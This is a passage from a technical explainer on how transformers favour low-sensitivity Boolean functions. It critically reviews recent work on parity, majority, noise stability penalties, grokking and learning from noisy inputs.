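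Layer normalisation can make up the difference. It subtracts the mean of a list of internal values and divides the list by its standard deviation, so if the values are nearly equal, it enlarges tiny differences between them. Hahn and Rofin prove a trade-off between this enlargement and the size of the weights. If C is a quantity that grows with the weights, then, apart from a small correction,

C · (mean squared enlargement) ≥ average sensitivity / √(n ln n).

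For parity, the right side is 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits, so either the weights or the enlargement must grow with input length. The right side stays below 1 for majority and approaches zero for a single bit.

A layer that enlarges tiny differences in its input also enlarges the effect of tiny changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin consider a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 and move its weights a small distance in a random direction. On long enough strings, the mean squared change in the output is then at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity this lower bound is about 1, the same error as always outputting 0, so the minimum is extremely sharp. For majority and for a function that returns one input bit, the bound falls to zero as n grows, so the theorem does not imply a sharp minimum.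 In their experiments, the loss around trained transformers became steeper with longer inputs for parity but not noticeably for majority.

This theorem complements Ma and Ying's result that a flat minimum limits the input gradients. Together with gradient descent's tendency to avoid sharp minima, it gives a plausible reason for the preference that Bhattamishra and colleagues observed. But the theorem is about the limit of very long strings and doesn't give a length at which parity becomes too hard.

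Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that the average hides something important. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, but neither does the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always matters. Majority has an enormous number. They prove that if layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation, almost every choice of weights gives a function with at least

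n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings for all large enough n, where D is the width of the transformer and L the number of layers. With D = 129 and L = 4, this is n¹¹, or 10²² strings for 100 bits. Majority has about 10³⁰ at that length.

Functions with fewer such strings take up zero volume in the space of weights, so random initial weights will almost surely miss them. Kövér and colleagues call these functions unlearnable, including the first-bit function, whose average sensitivity is only 1. Yet in experiments, transformers learn such sparse functions well. These findings are compatible because the theorem requires one fixed set of weights to classify strings of every length with a constant margin, while an experiment tests a limited range of lengths. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers can represent sparse functions if their attention scores grow with the logarithm of the string length.

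Real networks also add a small constant to the denominator in layer normalisation. Kövér and colleagues prove that transformers with this term can meet their standard only for constant functions, so failing it is weak evidence about inputs of ordinary length. They also find that most strings are insensitive for randomly initialised transformers, that this tendency persists after training, and that transformers reliably learn majority. They conjecture that majority takes up a positive volume of weight space.

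### Noise stability in language models

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) propose replacing average sensitivity with noise stability, which perturbs all the tokens at once. They argue, in part, that average sensitivity fails to capture how much language models depend on a few tokens. They used gradients with respect to the embeddings to measure the influence of each position in texts of 256 tokens. Every token had some influence, but the first and last had the most.

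Haris and colleagues found that only five to ten tokens each have at least a tenth of the total influence. This shows that influence is concentrated, since an even spread would give each token 0.4%. They say a theorem by Friedgut would allow up to 1,024 such tokens, but the influences add up to the total, so there can't be more than ten, and the low count isn't evidence against average sensitivity.

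They also calculated upper limits on the energy at degree 15 or higher for four older language models:

| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The upper bounds from noise stability are lower for all four models. This is expected because they approach the bounds from average sensitivity as the noise gets weaker, so with a well-chosen noise level they are never higher. The low values suggest that these models behave like low-degree functions, but a model whose output barely depended on the text would also have low values.

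Haris and colleagues further study how stability changes from layer to layer. For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ, the expected product of their ReLU outputs is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / 2π.

They treat this value as the correlation entering the next layer, and find that it settles near 0.21 after many layers. But the formula gives 0.5 even for two identical inputs (ρ = 1), because a ReLU halves the average squared signal. Much of the apparent loss of stability therefore comes from the signal shrinking. If we divide by the average squared signal at every layer, the value rises towards 1 instead.

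The paper's practical proposal is a training penalty. At each step, the method makes a noisy copy of the input by replacing some tokens with random ones, then penalises differences between the network's class probabilities for the two versions. Haris and colleagues tested the penalty on tasks that show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, often suddenly.

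One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network generalised after about 3,300 steps with the penalty and 4,500 without it. The paper calls this a 36% acceleration because 4,500 is about 36% more than 3,300, but the penalty reduces the number of steps by only 27%. It also adds a forward pass to each step, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about a third as much computation as an ordinary training step. The 3,300 steps with the penalty therefore take about as much computation as 4,400 without it, so the penalty saves almost no computation on this task.

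The effect was larger in a test on Wikipedia text, where a small transformer reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. That model had a vocabulary of 500 tokens, read 20 tokens at a time and trained on 1,000 examples. Haris and colleagues tried many penalty settings on it. It's hard to say whether the gain would carry over to a language model of ordinary size.

It is also unclear why the penalty speeds up grokking. The penalty cannot change the stability of a network that has solved a task exactly, because the task determines the function that the network computes. On sparse parity, stability has to fall during training. The parity of k bits has stability ρᵏ, or 0.125 for three bits at ρ = 0.5, and an untrained transformer starts much higher. Haris and colleagues found that, without the penalty, stability began to fall well before the validation loss did, which makes it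 a useful early sign of generalisation. They credit Vasudeva and colleagues with showing that average sensitivity can also track progress in grokking. Perhaps the penalty discourages memorisation early in training, but these experiments do not test that.

### When the right answer is sensitive

Low sensitivity gives a trained network some protection against noise. If each input bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. For an average sensitivity of 1.5 and a flip rate of 2%, this bound is 3%. A network that is accurate on clean strings will therefore be nearly as accurate on slightly noisy ones.

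In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network trained on noisy inputs would still learn the function that produced the labels. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits before showing it to the network. They tested the trained network on clean strings.

Transformers passed this test for sparse parities and for the majority of an odd number of bits. The researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs with different initial weights and settings. With 2,000 noisy examples of the majority of 5 bits out of 20 or 40, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM at moderate noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

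Parity and odd majorities are special, however, because the function that produced the labels is also the best predictor on noisy strings. This is not true of the function that is "yes" only if three particular bits are all 1. If each bit flips with probability 0.25 and we see 1s in those three bits, the chance that the clean bits were also all 1s is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore "no", as it is for every other noisy string. A predictor that always outputs "no" has zero sensitivity, while the true function has an average sensitivity of 0.75, and the predictor is wrong on one clean string in eight.

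Peters and colleagues found that transformers typically failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. The failures were most common when the best predictor for noisy data was less sensitive than the true function. The researchers attribute the failures to this difference combined with the transformer's preference for low sensitivity.

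In the three-bit example, though, any learner that minimises its error rate on noisy data will answer "no" every time, with or without a preference for low sensitivity. The preference makes a difference only when two functions do about equally well on the noisy data. Peters and colleagues constructed such cases, and the transformers settled on the wrong function. They report that an extra penalty on high sensitivity let the transformers escape the wrong function. This is surprising, because such a penalty would seem to reinforce the preference they hold responsible.

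The noisy data contain enough information to recover the true function. Noise multiplies the estimated coefficient of each product of degree k by (1 − 2p)ᵏ, so if p is known, a low-degree learner can divide by this factor. With p = 0.25 and k = 3, this multiplies both the estimate and its sampling error by 8, so the learner needs 64 times as many examples for the same accuracy. LSTMs, which are less biased towards low sensitivity, also failed.

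Many useful tasks, such as arithmetic and decoding error-correcting codes, have answers that are sensitive to small input changes even without noise. Changing one digit in a sum changes the result, so Peters and colleagues expect models trained on noisy text to struggle with arithmetic.

Finding a sensitive function can also be hard for any method that relies on averages. Suppose the labels are the parity of an unknown subset of 50 bits. Zhao considers a learner that can only estimate how strongly the labels correlate with functions it chooses. If the estimates are accurate to 0.001, each one can detect at most a million of the 10¹⁵ possible subsets, so the learner may need about a billion estimates. Gradient descent also relies on averages over examples, which suggests that it faces a similar obstacle. But if the labels have no noise, each example gives a linear equation for the unknown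 subset, and a computer can solve for the subset with little more than 50 examples.

The obstacle is much smaller for sparse parities. There are only 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits out of 40, which helps explain why transformers can learn these parities.

Breaking a sensitive task into steps can also help. Hahn and Rofin note that the sharp minima for parity disappear if the transformer has a scratchpad where it can record the parity of the bits read so far. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its average sensitivity is 2, however long the string is.
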